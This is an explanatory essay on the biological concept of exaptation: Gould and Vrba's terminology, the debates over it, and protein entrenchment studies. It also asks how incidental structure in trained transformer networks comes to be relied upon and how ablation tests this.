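# Exaptation in trained neural networks: how incidental structure comes to be relied upon

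## What exaptation means, and what it could mean in a network

In evolutionary biology, an exaptation is a trait that helps an organism now but that natural selection did not shape for its present use. The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined the word in 1982. Machine-learning researchers have since found similar cases in artificial neural networks, where the rest of a network depends on structure that looks like a by-product of its design or training. In some image models, for instance, a handful of vectors grow far longer than their neighbours, and later layers appear to use them. Whether "exaptation" is a good name for such cases depends on what biologists mean by it and how much of that meaning applies outside biology.

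The standard example of exaptation is older than the word. An infant's skull consists of bony plates separated by open seams, called sutures, which let the plates slide over one another during birth so that the head passes more easily. In an undated manuscript note, *The open suture in the skull of human infants*, Darwin recorded that people often cited this as a case of adaptation. He doubted it because young birds and reptiles also have open sutures, though they only have to get out of an egg. He reasoned that the sutures must have some other cause and that mammals merely took advantage of them in birth. Darwin put the argument into *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, where he granted that the sutures might even be indispensable for birth. Darwin Online's comparison of editions shows no change to the passage between 1859 and 1872.

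The argument depends on comparing related species. If a trait is also present in relatives that don't use it in the same way, it probably did not arise for that use. Selection may still have adjusted the sutures of mammals later, for example by changing when they close.

### Two meanings of adaptation

Darwin's passage raises two questions about the sutures, where they came from and what good they do now. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, called these the criteria of historical genesis and current utility, and complained that biologists used the word "adaptation" for both. George Williams, in a 1966 book, had reserved the word for features that selection built for the role they now perform. Walter Bock had applied it to any feature that helps an organism survive and reproduce, whatever its history. The sutures are therefore a vital adaptation for birth in Bock's sense but not an adaptation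 for birth in Williams's, even though the two could agree on all the facts about skulls.

Some of Gould and Vrba's colleagues preferred Bock's definition because it is easier to work with. A biologist can observe what a feature does today and run experiments on it, whereas the path by which it arose is harder to reconstruct and sometimes lost for good. Gould and Vrba accepted the practical point and kept Bock's concept under a new name, aptation. They then divided aptations by history:

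| Origin of the feature | How it got its present use | Name of the feature | Name of what it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection shaped it for its present use | Directly | Adaptation | Function |
| Selection shaped it for a different use | Co-option | Exaptation | Effect |
| Selection did not shape it directly | Co-option | Exaptation | Effect |

Co-option is the step at which an existing feature first gets a new use. A feature that contributes nothing to fitness is a nonaptation, and nonaptations are the raw material for the bottom row. The distinction between function and effect depends only on a feature's history, not on how much the feature matters. Easing birth is an effect of the sutures, and it would remain an effect even if every mammal without sutures died at birth. Evidence that a feature is indispensable therefore doesn't show that selection made it for that purpose, and much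 of the difficulty in interpreting neural networks comes from the same gap between what a feature is needed for and why it arose.

### Features selected for one use and put to another

Feathers are Gould and Vrba's main example of a trait that was selected for one purpose and later served another. Gould and Vrba took their scenario from other palaeontologists and said they did not vouch for it. In this scenario, feathers first kept an ancestor of birds warm. Larger feathers on the arms then helped it catch insects, and those feathers later made flight possible. In a further step, the African black heron spreads its wings over shallow water and can see fish in the shade. This behaviour is new, but the heron's wings do not seem to differ from those of close relatives that hunt in other ways.

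A co-opted feature arose for other reasons and is rarely perfect for its new job, so selection usually goes on to modify it. Gould and Vrba called these modifications secondary adaptations, and they expected any complex organ to be a mixture of old adaptations, exaptations and later modifications.

They also named the evidence that would settle the feather case: a small running dinosaur, ancestral to birds and covered in feathers. Palaeontologists have since found many such fossils, mostly in Early Cretaceous rocks in China. *The origin and early evolution of feathers* (Xu and Barrett, 2025) reviewed them and concluded that feathers appeared before both birds and flight. The earliest known feathers in theropods, the dinosaur group that includes the ancestors of birds, were single filaments, most likely for insulation, camouflage or display, or several of these at once. Branched feathers came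 later, and feathers with the lopsided vanes of a modern flight feather later still. This is roughly the order one would expect if flight came late and selection then modified existing feathers for it.

The fossils give less support to the details of the old scenario. *The wings before the bird* used physical models to estimate how much feathered forelimbs could have helped various dinosaurs move. Most of the non-avian species fell short of the minimum for powered flight or for running up slopes with the help of flapping. Some of them had arm feathers more than 100 millimetres long, which is a lot to grow for so little help in moving about. The paper suggests display or brooding as the likelier reason. We can know that a feature did not arise for its present role without knowing why it arose. Feathers, for example, are exaptations for flight, as Gould and Vrba supposed, but their original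 use remains uncertain.

### Features that selection did not build at all

Darwin also discussed a palm (a bamboo, in the first two editions) that climbs tall trees using hooks at the ends of its branches. Because many trees that do not climb have similar hooks, he suggested in the editions up to 1866 that the hooks may have arisen from "unknown laws of growth" and that the plant had made use of them afterwards. By 1869, the distribution of thorny species in Africa and South America had led him to suggest that the hooks might first have developed as a defence against browsing animals. In the table's terms, he moved the hooks from the bottom row to the middle one, but they were an exaptation for climbing on either account.

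Gould and Vrba thought the bottom row was the neglected one and the reason a new word was needed. Biologists already had a term, preadaptation, for a feature selected for one job and later useful for another, but they had none for a useful feature with no earlier job. Three years before, Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, had illustrated how such a feature comes about. The dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on rounded arches, and wherever two arches meet at a right angle they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. A dome on arches cannot avoid these spaces. Each of the four holds a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water, who represents one of the biblical rivers, and the design fits so well that a visitor might suppose the space was made for it.

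In biology, a spandrel is a feature that arises as a by-product of other features. Gould (1997), in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, defended the term against critics who disputed both its architectural basis and the claim that architectural spandrels are by-products. The term describes how a feature originated and doesn't imply that the feature has a use. A spandrel with no use is a nonaptation, and it becomes an exaptation only if it is co-opted.

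The best biological case in the 1979 paper comes from the palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher. A chevron-like pattern recurs across the molluscs, in colour, raised ribs, grooves and the mineral structure of the shell. In most species it seems to do nothing. Some clams have it as colouring even though they live buried in sediment, or under an outer layer so thick that the colours never show. A few species do use it. In the clam *Corculum cardissa*, the pattern forms translucent triangles in an otherwise opaque shell, and algae that live inside the clam sit beneath them. Seilacher also noticed that the pattern varies much less where it has a function than where it has none. This difference helps distinguish the general pattern, which growth seems to produce without selection for it, from the few instances that selection has since acted on.

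Besides by-products, Gould and Lewontin listed features that arise without selection through genetic drift, the chance changes in gene frequency that occur because populations are finite. Drift can spread a gene variant through an entire population even if the variant is useless or somewhat harmful.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the network cases involve transformers, the design behind current language models and many image models. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are word fragments in a language model and small square patches in an image model. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that may be thousands of entries long. Each position in the list is called a channel.

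The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the current vectors, computes something and adds the result to them. Engineers call the running total the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream rather than replacing it, whatever an early layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. Until then, every later layer can read it, whether or not it was useful when it first appeared.

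Information moves between tokens through attention. Each layer has several attention heads. For a given token, a head computes a score s for every token it may look at, and the softmax function turns the m scores into weights:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₘ))

The head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, which are computed from those tokens. The weights are all positive and add up to one, so the head cannot give every token zero weight when none is relevant. It can bring its output close to zero only by concentrating its weight on tokens whose value vectors are tiny or cancel each other out.

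Before a layer reads the stream, most current language models rescale each vector with RMSNorm, short for root-mean-square normalisation. For a vector x with n channels:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n + ε)

Here g is a learned multiplier for each channel and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (Many image models use LayerNorm, which is similar but also subtracts the mean.) All the channels share one denominator, so an extreme value in one of them shrinks the rest. If four channels each hold 1 and every g equals 1, RMSNorm leaves them unchanged. If one of them changes to 100, the denominator rises to about 50. The large channel then comes out at about 2 and the other three at about 0.02, so the outlier dominates the input to a downstream layer.

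Training sets the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what every layer computes. It starts from random values. The loss is a single number that measures how bad the network's outputs are; for a language model it is usually the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The gradient consists of the slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step downhill:

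w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of data, and the optimiser, the procedure that applies the update, often rescales the step for each weight separately.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step by multiplying it by (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is a small constant. With η at 0.0001 and λ at 0.1, a weight that has no effect on the loss takes about 69,000 steps to lose half its size. A finished network can therefore still contain plenty of useless structure.

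### Taking a part away

Ablation means removing or overwriting a component to see what changes. Researchers do it in several ways:

- Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs, which removes whatever varied from one input to the next and keeps the constant part.
- Resampling ablation substitutes the output that the component gave on some other input, picked at random. The rest of the network receives a realistic value that has nothing to do with the input at hand.
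- Retraining without the component means training a network from the start with the component missing or blocked. A weaker version removes it from a finished network and continues training for a while.

The first three leave all the other weights unchanged. If performance suffers, the network depends on the component, and the rise in loss measures how much. Retraining measures how replaceable the component is, meaning how closely a network that never had it can match the original performance. A network may fail immediately when a component is removed, even though an otherwise identical network trained without it would perform just as well.

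In Gould and Vrba's terms, ablating part of a finished network tests its current utility. The experimenter can delete exactly one thing and hold the rest fixed, which is rarely possible in field biology. But ablation doesn't reveal the part's historical genesis, just as the usefulness of skull sutures during a difficult birth doesn't reveal how sutures originated.

### From selection to gradient descent

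In a neural network, the gradient of the loss corresponds to natural selection, because it changes structures according to how they affect performance. A training run corresponds to a lineage, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, correspond to its fossils. A structure is an adaptation if it arose because it lowered the training loss in the role it now plays. It is an exaptation if it lowers the loss now but arose for another role or for none.

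The last possibility can occur because the gradient drives training but does not determine everything in a trained network. Traces of the random starting values can persist. A step that improves one computation also alters others that happen to share its weights, much as selection on one trait also changes other traits affected by the same genes. The optimiser's rescaling and weight decay change weights for reasons other than lowering the loss. The architecture also imposes requirements that training cannot remove. Softmax is rather like the arches of St Mark's in this respect, because it makes attention weights sum to one, so a head must place attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. Structure from any of these sources is incidental, meaning that it did not arise because it lowered the loss, and like a spandrel it may or may not come to be used.

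Networks also have an analogue of the feather kind of reuse. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), an independent, self-funded project, used unaltered attention heads from a pretrained language model on tasks outside language. An appendix, citing Gould and Vrba, uses the term exaptation for a head that was shaped by copying text and then recruited for a similar computation elsewhere. The comparison is apt, but it is only a comparison, and here the experimenter carried out the co-option.

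The machine-learning researcher Naomi Saphra has argued most forcefully for the historical side of the analogy. In her Gradient essay *Interpretability Creationism*, she grants that gradient descent is not literally evolution, but objects to methods that examine only a model's final state. She argues that without knowing how a model developed, it is hard to tell a pleasing story from a useful analysis. An interview with her in Quanta Magazine (2025) raises the converse of exaptation, that structures in language models which look important may be vestiges the model no longer uses.

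The translation from biology to networks fails in at least three places. One is that training has no population. Natural selection works on differences among individuals, some of which leave more offspring than others, while a training run contains only one network at a time. Researchers can train ten networks from ten random starts, and often should, but the ten never compete. Without a population there is also no drift in the geneticist's sense, though random starting weights and randomly drawn batches introduce chance of a different sort.

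Networks also don't reproduce, and their weights persist as long as nothing changes them. An organism's genes have to build a new body in every generation, and much of what Gould and Lewontin meant by constraint comes from the difficulty of altering the early stages of that process without wrecking the later ones.

For exaptation, the most important difference between gradient descent and natural selection is that gradient descent adjusts every weight at once, each in a direction that should lower the loss. Mutations arise without regard to their usefulness and selection then sorts them, a step that gradient descent skips. Gradient descent has no more foresight than selection. Each gradient reflects only the loss on the current batch, so a structure cannot arise because it will be useful a thousand steps later. But as soon as a structure affects the loss, the next update begins to modify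 both the structure and everything that reads it. The black heron could put its wing to a new use without the wing changing, but it is hard to imagine a structure being reused unaltered in a network that is still training. The clear cases of unaltered reuse will be ones like *Borrowed Geometry*, where the weights are frozen.

It is an open question how much this difference between the two processes affects a network's internal structure. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks from an open-ended evolutionary search with networks trained by gradient descent on the same small task, generating a single image. They proposed that good performance can coexist with what they call a "fractured entangled representation". If the route to a solution shapes its internal form that strongly, findings about evolved systems will not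 carry over to trained ones without separate evidence. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects on other grounds to a much bolder use of the analogy, the argument that AI capabilities will leap ahead during training because human capabilities outran evolution. Exaptation depends less on the analogy, since it requires only a process that retains structure according to its consequences and a history in which a structure's origin and use can differ.

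That history can be very short in a network. Feathers existed for millions of years before any animal flew with them, and fossils survive from that period. In a network, a by-product may appear and gain a use within a few hundred updates. Checkpoints saved every few thousand updates would then show the structure and its use appearing together, as they would if the gradient had built the structure for that use.

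## How biologists dispute what counts as an exaptation

Critics of Gould and Vrba argue that the interval between a feature's origin and its new use leaves almost nothing for the term "exaptation" to describe. Every adaptation developed from an earlier structure that had a different function or none. Once a lineage puts that structure to a new use, selection starts to modify it for that use, and Gould and Vrba themselves define the result as an adaptation. "Exaptation" would then describe only the moment of the changeover, and every trait has such moments in its past.

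The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the first half of this argument in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He wrote that every adaptation is an exaptation of one sort or another, and called this trivial, "since no function is eternal". Any structure, traced back far enough, had a predecessor with another use or no use at all. *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) quotes Dennett's passage to answer it.

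### The wing and the flipper

Mayer (2015), in *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form*, disputes a video's description of penguin wings as an exaptation. He prefers to speak of sequential adaptations, because each modification was useful when it spread. Selection turned the forelegs that certain dinosaurs used to get about into wings, and in penguins it then turned wings into flippers, whose solid, sturdy, flattened and sharp-edged bones help in diving. The earliest known fossil penguins were already flightless swimmers but lacked some of these features. Mayer thinks "exaptation" treats the flipper as a single thing without a history, and he calls the word "vacuous" if it means only that later adaptations build on existing structures.

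Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Adaptation, Perfection, Function*, ask why the first selection pressure on a trait should have a special status. Biologists call something an adaptation to explain why it exists, including why it still exists today. Flight is as relevant as warmth to explaining why there are so many feathers. Darwin suggested that angry primates first bared their teeth in preparation for an attack, and that the gesture later came to signal anger. Humans rarely fight with their teeth but still bare them in anger. For Sterelny and Griffiths, a trait is an adaptation for every purpose that helps to explain its survival to the present. They distinguish these purposes from benefits that have played no part in past selection. Reading, for example, is very useful, but it probably depends on older mental capacities that have not changed in the few thousand years since people invented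 it.

Gould and Vrba had already offered an answer by distinguishing a co-opted feature from its secondary adaptations. In their example, the order and arrangement of the limb bones in four-limbed vertebrates is an exaptation for walking on land, while many details of the bones' shape and of the muscles are secondary adaptations for it. Likewise, the basic plan of the penguin's wing is an exaptation for swimming, and the solid, flattened bones are secondary adaptations. Later selection adds new adaptations without changing where the basic plan came from, so the plan remains an exaptation.

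In *Exaptation Revisited*, published fifteen years after Gould's death, the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd and Gould (2017) add that a trait is an exaptation only relative to a particular use. A trait that selection favoured for one use cannot be an exaptation for that use, but it can be one for another. Feathers could be an adaptation for warmth and, in the same animal, an exaptation for early flight.

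This reply works only to the extent that biologists can tell the old part from the new. That is fairly easy with limb bones and harder with a flight feather, which selection has reworked throughout. Buss and colleagues concede that the distinction may be one of degree. They still find it useful because an earlier role can explain features that the present role does not, such as the heat-retaining properties of feathers, which do nothing for flight.

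Gould and Vrba also conceded, though their critics usually overlook it, that they would not have written their paper if every exaptation had begun as an adaptation for something else. Penguin wings and bared teeth are therefore poor tests of their main claim, which concerned useful features that began with no use. Mayer does object to that claim, saying that the word "exaptation" misleads people by suggesting that non-adaptive processes are at work. But a series of adaptations in penguins doesn't show how common useful by-products are elsewhere. Dennett's point doesn't show this either, because even if every trait was useless at some stage in its remote past, a given trait may or may not have had another use when its present one began.

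### New definitions for the same bones

Other biologists respond by removing history from the definition of adaptation. Reeve and Sherman (2001), in *Adaptations*, define an adaptation as the variant of a trait with the highest reproductive success among a well-specified set of variants in a given environment. They had argued for looking at current effects since 1993. Sterelny and Griffiths trace this approach to doubts about whether biologists can reconstruct evolutionary histories accurately.

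The definition gives biologists something to measure, but the result depends on which variants they compare. In an infant's skull, open sutures presumably do better than sutures that fused before birth, but they might not do better than some other way of getting a large head through a narrow birth canal, if one were available. The same is true of networks, where ablation and retraining compare a component with different alternatives.

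In 2013, Larson, Stephens and colleagues kept the word "exaptation" but changed its meaning in *Exapting Exaptation*. They counted evolutionary biology articles from 1993 to 2012 and found that use of "exaptation" and related words had been falling since 1997 relative to "adaptation" and its relatives. They attributed the decline to the lack of a definition that separates the two. Most traits face several selection pressures at once, and the balance among them shifts over time and across places, so there is often no clean switch from one use to another.

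Historians of technology had found the word much more useful than biologists had. Engineers developed the magnetron for radar, and people later used its microwaves to heat food. Carnival performers in Trinidad made steel drums out of oil containers. Larson and colleagues proposed restricting "exaptation" to cases like these, in which somebody decided on the new use. They would call everything that blind selection produces an adaptation. Selective breeding could still produce exaptations, because breeders often pick out traits that had no adaptive value and develop them for human purposes.

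This gives a clear test, but for a different question from the one Gould and Vrba asked. Feathers would no longer count as exaptations for flight, whatever their original function. Nothing that arises within a training run would count either, because gradient descent, like natural selection, has no foresight. The reuse of attention heads in *Borrowed Geometry* would count, because the experimenter chose it.

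Applied to the penguin, the five vocabularies give these results:

| Whose terms | Wing skeleton inherited from flying birds | Solid, flattened bones that came later |
|---|---|---|
| Gould and Vrba | Exaptation for swimming | Secondary adaptation for swimming |
| Mayer | Primary adaptation, for flight | Secondary adaptation, for swimming |
| Sterelny and Griffiths | Adaptation for flight and for swimming | Adaptation for swimming |
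| Reeve and Sherman | Adaptation, if no rival variant in the set reproduces better | Adaptation, on the same condition |
| Larson and colleagues | Adaptation | Adaptation |

Everyone in the table could agree on the facts about the skeleton, including that it came from flying ancestors and that selection for swimming later altered it, so to that extent the dispute is about words.

### What someone has to show

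The disagreement about evidence affects which claims about a trait's past people accept. Buss and colleagues ask anyone who calls a trait an exaptation to specify which earlier adaptation or by-product was co-opted, what caused the co-opting, and how the trait now contributes to survival or reproduction.

In 1991, Gould proposed that religion, reading, writing, fine art, commerce and war were side consequences of the large human brain. Buss and colleagues ask what did the co-opting in such cases. They argue that people, not natural selection, took up reading and writing, just as tennis players use their hands for something hands did not evolve to do. In their view, such activities are new uses of existing traits and have no biological function, so they do not meet Gould's own definition of an exaptation, which requires a contribution to fitness.

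Anyone who claims that a trait is a by-product should also identify the adaptation that produced it and explain why the two go together. Bones are white because they contain a lot of calcium, and selection presumably favoured the calcium for strength. The navel is a by-product of the umbilical cord. Buss and colleagues distinguish by-products from noise, which is random variation with no such link to anything useful. The same distinction applies to networks. If softmax forces a head to place attention somewhere, the resulting pattern is a by-product of the attention mechanism, while a trace of the random starting weights is closer to noise. Either could later become useful, but a researcher would look for their origins in different places.

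Biologists have a separate test for adaptation, called special design. A feature passes if it is so complex, efficient, reliable and precise in solving a problem that it is very unlikely to be a side effect or the result of chance. If a hypothesis about a trait's function fails, Buss and colleagues say researchers can look for a flaw in the test, try a different function, or consider that the trait is a by-product. To support the by-product explanation, they suggest tracing how the side effect came about and trying to disconfirm all the existing functional explanations.

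In 2002 Andrews, Gangestad and Matthews took a similar position in *Adaptationism: How to carry out an exaptationist program*, whose title presents the search for adaptations as the way to find exaptations. In a published commentary, Dannemiller (2002) said they had accused Gould and his colleagues of giving no evidentiary criteria for their alternatives, but thought the accusation wrong. Another commentary, Schaller's *The Evidentiary Standard of Special Design is a Little Bit Like Heaven* (2002), valued special design mainly as a guide to new discoveries, even where nobody can demonstrate it convincingly.

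Lloyd and Gould object that others' standards for exaptation already rest on an adaptationist view. The objection has some force against any rule that researchers must rule out every functional explanation before accepting a by-product one. An ingenious researcher can always propose another function, so a by-product explanation might never be accepted. But the objection gives no reason to stop requiring a mechanism, since without one researchers could call any trait a by-product as easily as they could insist that it has a function.

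Gould and Vrba's account of the spotted hyena comes close to meeting that demand. Female spotted hyenas have external genitals that look almost exactly like a male's, and hyenas inspect one another's genitals when they meet. The zoologist Hans Kruuk had concluded that the females' anatomy evolved for this greeting, since he could think of no other purpose. Gould and Vrba suggested instead that the anatomy was a by-product, and that the greeting could have come later. Females of this species are larger than males and dominate them, possibly because of high levels of androgens, the hormones that direct male development. The male and female organs grow from the same embryonic parts, and androgens push those parts towards the male form.

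Comparisons between hyena species fit the by-product account well. A 1979 study by Racey and Skinner found no difference in blood androgen between male and female spotted hyenas. In the two other hyena species that Gould and Vrba discussed, females had much lower levels than males, did not dominate them and did not have the unusual anatomy. But as Gould and Vrba pointed out, this does not prove the account, because it does not show which trait selection acted on. Selection might have favoured the anatomy for greetings and raised androgen levels to produce it, in which case the females' size and dominance would be the by-products.

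*Adaptations and History* (Lauder, Leroi and Rose, 1993) describes this as a general problem. Correlations among traits make it hard to infer past selection by comparing species, especially when a trait has arisen only once. This difficulty affects adaptations and by-products equally, so it gives neither side a reason to treat its explanation as the default.

Buss and colleagues also listed thirty recent findings about humans that came from thinking about adaptation, and could not find one that came from thinking about exaptations or spandrels. This is fair evidence that the idea of adaptation had produced more research by 1998. It is little evidence of how common by-products are, because researchers who look for adaptations will mostly report adaptations.

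### Does a co-opted trait have a function?

Lloyd and Gould insist on the original rule that exaptations have effects, not functions, and complain that other writers seized on a time when Gould misspoke. Buss and colleagues do speak of exapted functions, since on their account selection has to keep an exaptation in the population even in the rare cases where selection doesn't change the trait. They are not entirely consistent, though, because at one point they call any functional trait an adaptation if selection explains its "origin or maintenance", which would make every maintained exaptation an adaptation. Whether maintenance should count depends on what a function is, and philosophers have several theories of that.

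The selected-effect theory began in 1973 with the philosopher Larry Wright, who defined a thing's function as whatever it does that explains why it is there. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, reports a counterexample. A small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger rock, and the current would wash it away without the larger rock's weight. Holding up the larger rock explains why the small one is there, but nobody would call that its function. Ruth Millikan avoided the problem by restricting functions to things that belong to lineages of copies. A heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which explains why there are hearts now.

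One objection to defining function by natural selection is that William Harvey knew in the seventeenth century what the heart was for, long before anyone had heard of natural selection. As Sterelny and Griffiths recount, Millikan replied that the theory is about what functions are, not what people mean by the word. She compared it to physicists' discovery that heat is molecular motion. Karen Neander replied similarly that the theory may capture how biologists now use the word, if not ordinary usage.

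If selection at any time in the past counts, a penguin's wing has the function of flying as well as swimming. Penguins cannot fly, but the theory allows a trait to have a function it cannot perform. For example, a polar bear's white coat still has the function of camouflage when the bear is on grey concrete in a zoo.

Robert Cummins proposed the causal-role theory in 1975. It defines a part's function as its contribution to whichever capacity of the larger system a researcher wants to explain, regardless of the part's history. If that capacity is swimming, the function of a penguin's wing is to drive the penguin through the water, even if the wing first evolved for flight.

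Godfrey-Smith's modern history view keeps the historical approach but defines a trait's functions as the effects that led selection to maintain it recently. Selection built the basic wing for flight and has since kept it in penguins for swimming, so its function in penguins is swimming. On this view, a co-opted trait can have a function in the full sense, even if it began as a by-product, if selection has recently maintained it for its new use.

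The causal-role and modern history theories agree about penguins but not about every useful feature. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of fruit flies, which develop faster in hot places and end up smaller. Larger flies lose water less easily, which helps them in dry conditions. For one population in the Middle East, the hot areas are humid and the dry areas are cooler, so the flies grow large where they need to. Around Puerto Rico the hot areas are dry, so the same response to heat leaves the flies small where a large body would help. Godfrey-Smith supposes that this response is an inevitable result of fly metabolism, in which case selection has not kept it for its effect on water loss. On his view, adjusting body size to humidity is therefore a lucky benefit for the Middle Eastern flies and not a function. On Cummins's theory it can be a function, since it helps to explain how they cope with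 dry places.

The same disagreement arises over machines. In an example from Philip Kitcher that Godfrey-Smith discusses, a screw falls into a machine and makes a connection that the machine needs to work, though its designer did not know this. Kitcher says that the screw's function is to make that connection. Godfrey-Smith denies this, because the connection does not explain how the screw got there. They agree about what the screw does and how it arrived, so inspecting the machine further would not settle the dispute.

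Godfrey-Smith recommends keeping both senses of "function" without mixing them, and Allen and Bekoff (1994) also find a place for both in biology. Sentences that could carry either sense risk confusing the two. "The function of the myelin sheath is to help nerve cells conduct signals over long distances" may explain why brains contain myelin or how brains work. "The function of this attention head is to copy earlier text" has the same ambiguity, and ablation supports only the reading about how the network works.

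A claim about why the head is there needs a theory of function that fits how networks are trained. Millikan's theory fits badly because it relies on structures being copied from earlier ones, which doesn't happen in a network. Wright's simpler formula fits better. Godfrey-Smith notes that it already covers a case described by Fred Dretske, in which an animal's learning recruits an internal state because of what that state indicates. The formula would still have to exclude the rock in the stream, and one way to do that is to count only structures that gradient descent built or kept because of their effect on the loss.

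The modern history view also raises the factual question of what maintains a structure. *Proper Function and Recent Selection* objects that a trait with an obvious function may have undergone no recent selection for that function, either because the population had no variation for selection to act on or because selection kept the trait for some other effect. The paper proposes continuing usefulness as the better criterion. Both problems also arise in networks. A structure can persist for a long time because weight decay has not yet removed it. If it keeps its size long after decay should have shrunk it, the gradient is probably maintaining it, but may be preserving the weights for something else they do.

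## How an incidental feature becomes indispensable

Selection can maintain a feature because other parts have come to rely on it, even if the organism would have done just as well had the feature never appeared. This happens through entrenchment. A feature appears that brings no benefit but does too little harm for selection to remove it. Some changes elsewhere in the organism that would otherwise be harmful are now harmless, and a few of them spread. Removing the feature would then make those changes harmful, so selection keeps it.

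A living organism shows only the end of this process. Biologists have studied the earlier stages in proteins, whose history they can partly reconstruct. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and related species have slightly different versions of the same chain. By comparing many versions, researchers can infer the most likely sequence of a common ancestor's protein, make it and test it in a living cell.

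### A third part for a proton pump

All eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, have a molecular pump that makes certain compartments of the cell acidic by moving protons across membranes. Part of the pump is a rotating ring of proteins. In animals and most other eukaryotes, the ring contains one copy of the protein Vma16 and several copies of Vma3. In fungi, a third protein, Vma11, replaces one of the copies of Vma3. Vma3 and Vma11 descend from a single gene that duplicated roughly 800 million years ago or earlier. In yeast, a fungus, the pump needs all three proteins to work.

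In *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues (2012) tested whether Vma11 became essential by doing something new. They inferred the sequence of the protein as it was just before the duplication from 139 living relatives, synthesised the gene and put it into yeast that lacked parts of the ring. Yeast with a broken pump cannot grow in high concentrations of calcium chloride, so growth shows whether the added protein works.

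The ancestral protein restored growth in yeast without Vma3 and in yeast without Vma11, and partly restored it in yeast without either. Together with a reconstructed ancestor of Vma16, it restored growth in yeast that lacked all three. A ring with two kinds of protein can therefore do the job of the modern ring in a modern cell. Each reconstructed protein from after the duplication could replace only its own modern counterpart.

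The two copies had lost different abilities to fit with their neighbours. Finnigan and colleagues showed this by tethering each ancient protein to one side or the other of Vma16, which fixed its place in the ring. The protein from before the duplication worked on both sides, but the early Vma3 worked only on the clockwise side and the early Vma11 only on the anticlockwise side. Just after the duplication the copies were interchangeable, so either could lose one of its fits because the other copy still had it. Once each had lost a different fit, a complete ring needed both.

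Very little had to change for this to happen. The branches leading to the early Vma3 and Vma11 carry 25 and 31 amino acid changes, respectively. Putting just one change from the Vma11 branch into the ancestral protein left it unable to replace Vma3, and putting in one from the Vma3 branch greatly reduced its ability to replace Vma11. Mutations that damage an existing ability are far more common than mutations that create a new one, so this kind of history doesn't require much luck.

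The evidence that Vma11 became necessary without adding a new function is good, but it doesn't prove that every step was neutral. Finnigan and colleagues allow that specialisation may have increased fitness, and the change from the Vma11 branch did make the ancestral protein better at Vma11's job. They also said they did not know how general their result was. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* has since reported at least eight other duplications that resemble the fungal one. The original account's count of six proteins in the ring is out of date. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* gives eight and *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* gives ten, but the argument works with any of these numbers.

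The biologist Arlin Stoltzfus described the general form of the argument in 1999 and called it constructive neutral evolution. A system has some spare capacity, such as two interchangeable proteins. The spare capacity makes certain losses harmless, and after those losses the system needs what used to be spare. It has become more complex, although no step had to improve it. The review *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* considers reconstructing ancestors the best test of such claims, partly because the results can count against them. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, evolved from single proteins to pairs and then to groups of four. The pairing may have been neutral, but the step to four immediately brought useful new properties.

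### A part with no job

Vma11 has a function in the ring, although its ancestor could perform it too. A feature can also become indispensable without contributing anything.

In *A hydrophobic ratchet entrenches molecular complexes*, Hochberg and colleagues (2020) studied steroid receptors, proteins that turn genes on and off in response to hormones. Oestrogen receptors join in pairs through a large patch on the surface of each partner. The pairing has lasted for 450 million years, according to *A simple rule drives the evolution of useless complexity*, the university's account published by UChicago Medicine. When the team reconstructed the ancient receptors, they found that the patch made no detectable contribution to the proteins' function, although biologists would normally take such persistence as a sign that pairing is useful. Yet exposing the patch to water made the proteins less stable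 and caused them to clump together.

Some amino acids are hydrophobic, meaning that they dissolve in oil but not in water, and a protein usually folds with most of these inside. If a mutation puts a hydrophobic amino acid on the surface of a solitary protein, it tends to impair folding, and selection removes it. When two proteins pair up, however, each shields part of the other's surface from water, so hydrophobic mutations in the shielded area no longer do harm. Because mutation produces hydrophobic amino acids more often than a solitary protein could tolerate, they accumulate there, and eventually the partners can't separate without exposing a surface that has become too hydrophobic.

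This works like a ratchet. Pairing never has to be useful, and losing it is harmful only because of changes that pairing allowed to build up. Another branch of the same protein family stopped pairing in this way, but its members have an extra tail that folds over the corresponding patch. The patch apparently still had to be covered, though not necessarily by a second receptor.

Hochberg and colleagues also searched a database of protein structures and found signs of the ratchet in most of several hundred families. *An Assessment of Quaternary Structure Functionality in Homomer Protein Complexes* later examined complexes made of identical proteins. It agrees that the ratchet shapes the surfaces where these proteins meet, and that a substantial fraction of the complexes probably gain no biochemical function from assembling. But it found that mutation alone does not explain the surfaces' features.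 For instance, the amino acid cysteine is much rarer there than mutation alone would make it, probably because it can form unwanted bonds. Amino acids on these surfaces also tend to evolve together, most likely because that helps the proteins assemble correctly.

Selection evidently acts on these surfaces, but that doesn't show that pairing is useful in itself. Once a protein does badly alone, selection will favour changes that help it pair reliably. Evidence that selection has refined a feature can therefore be evidence that the feature has become entrenched.

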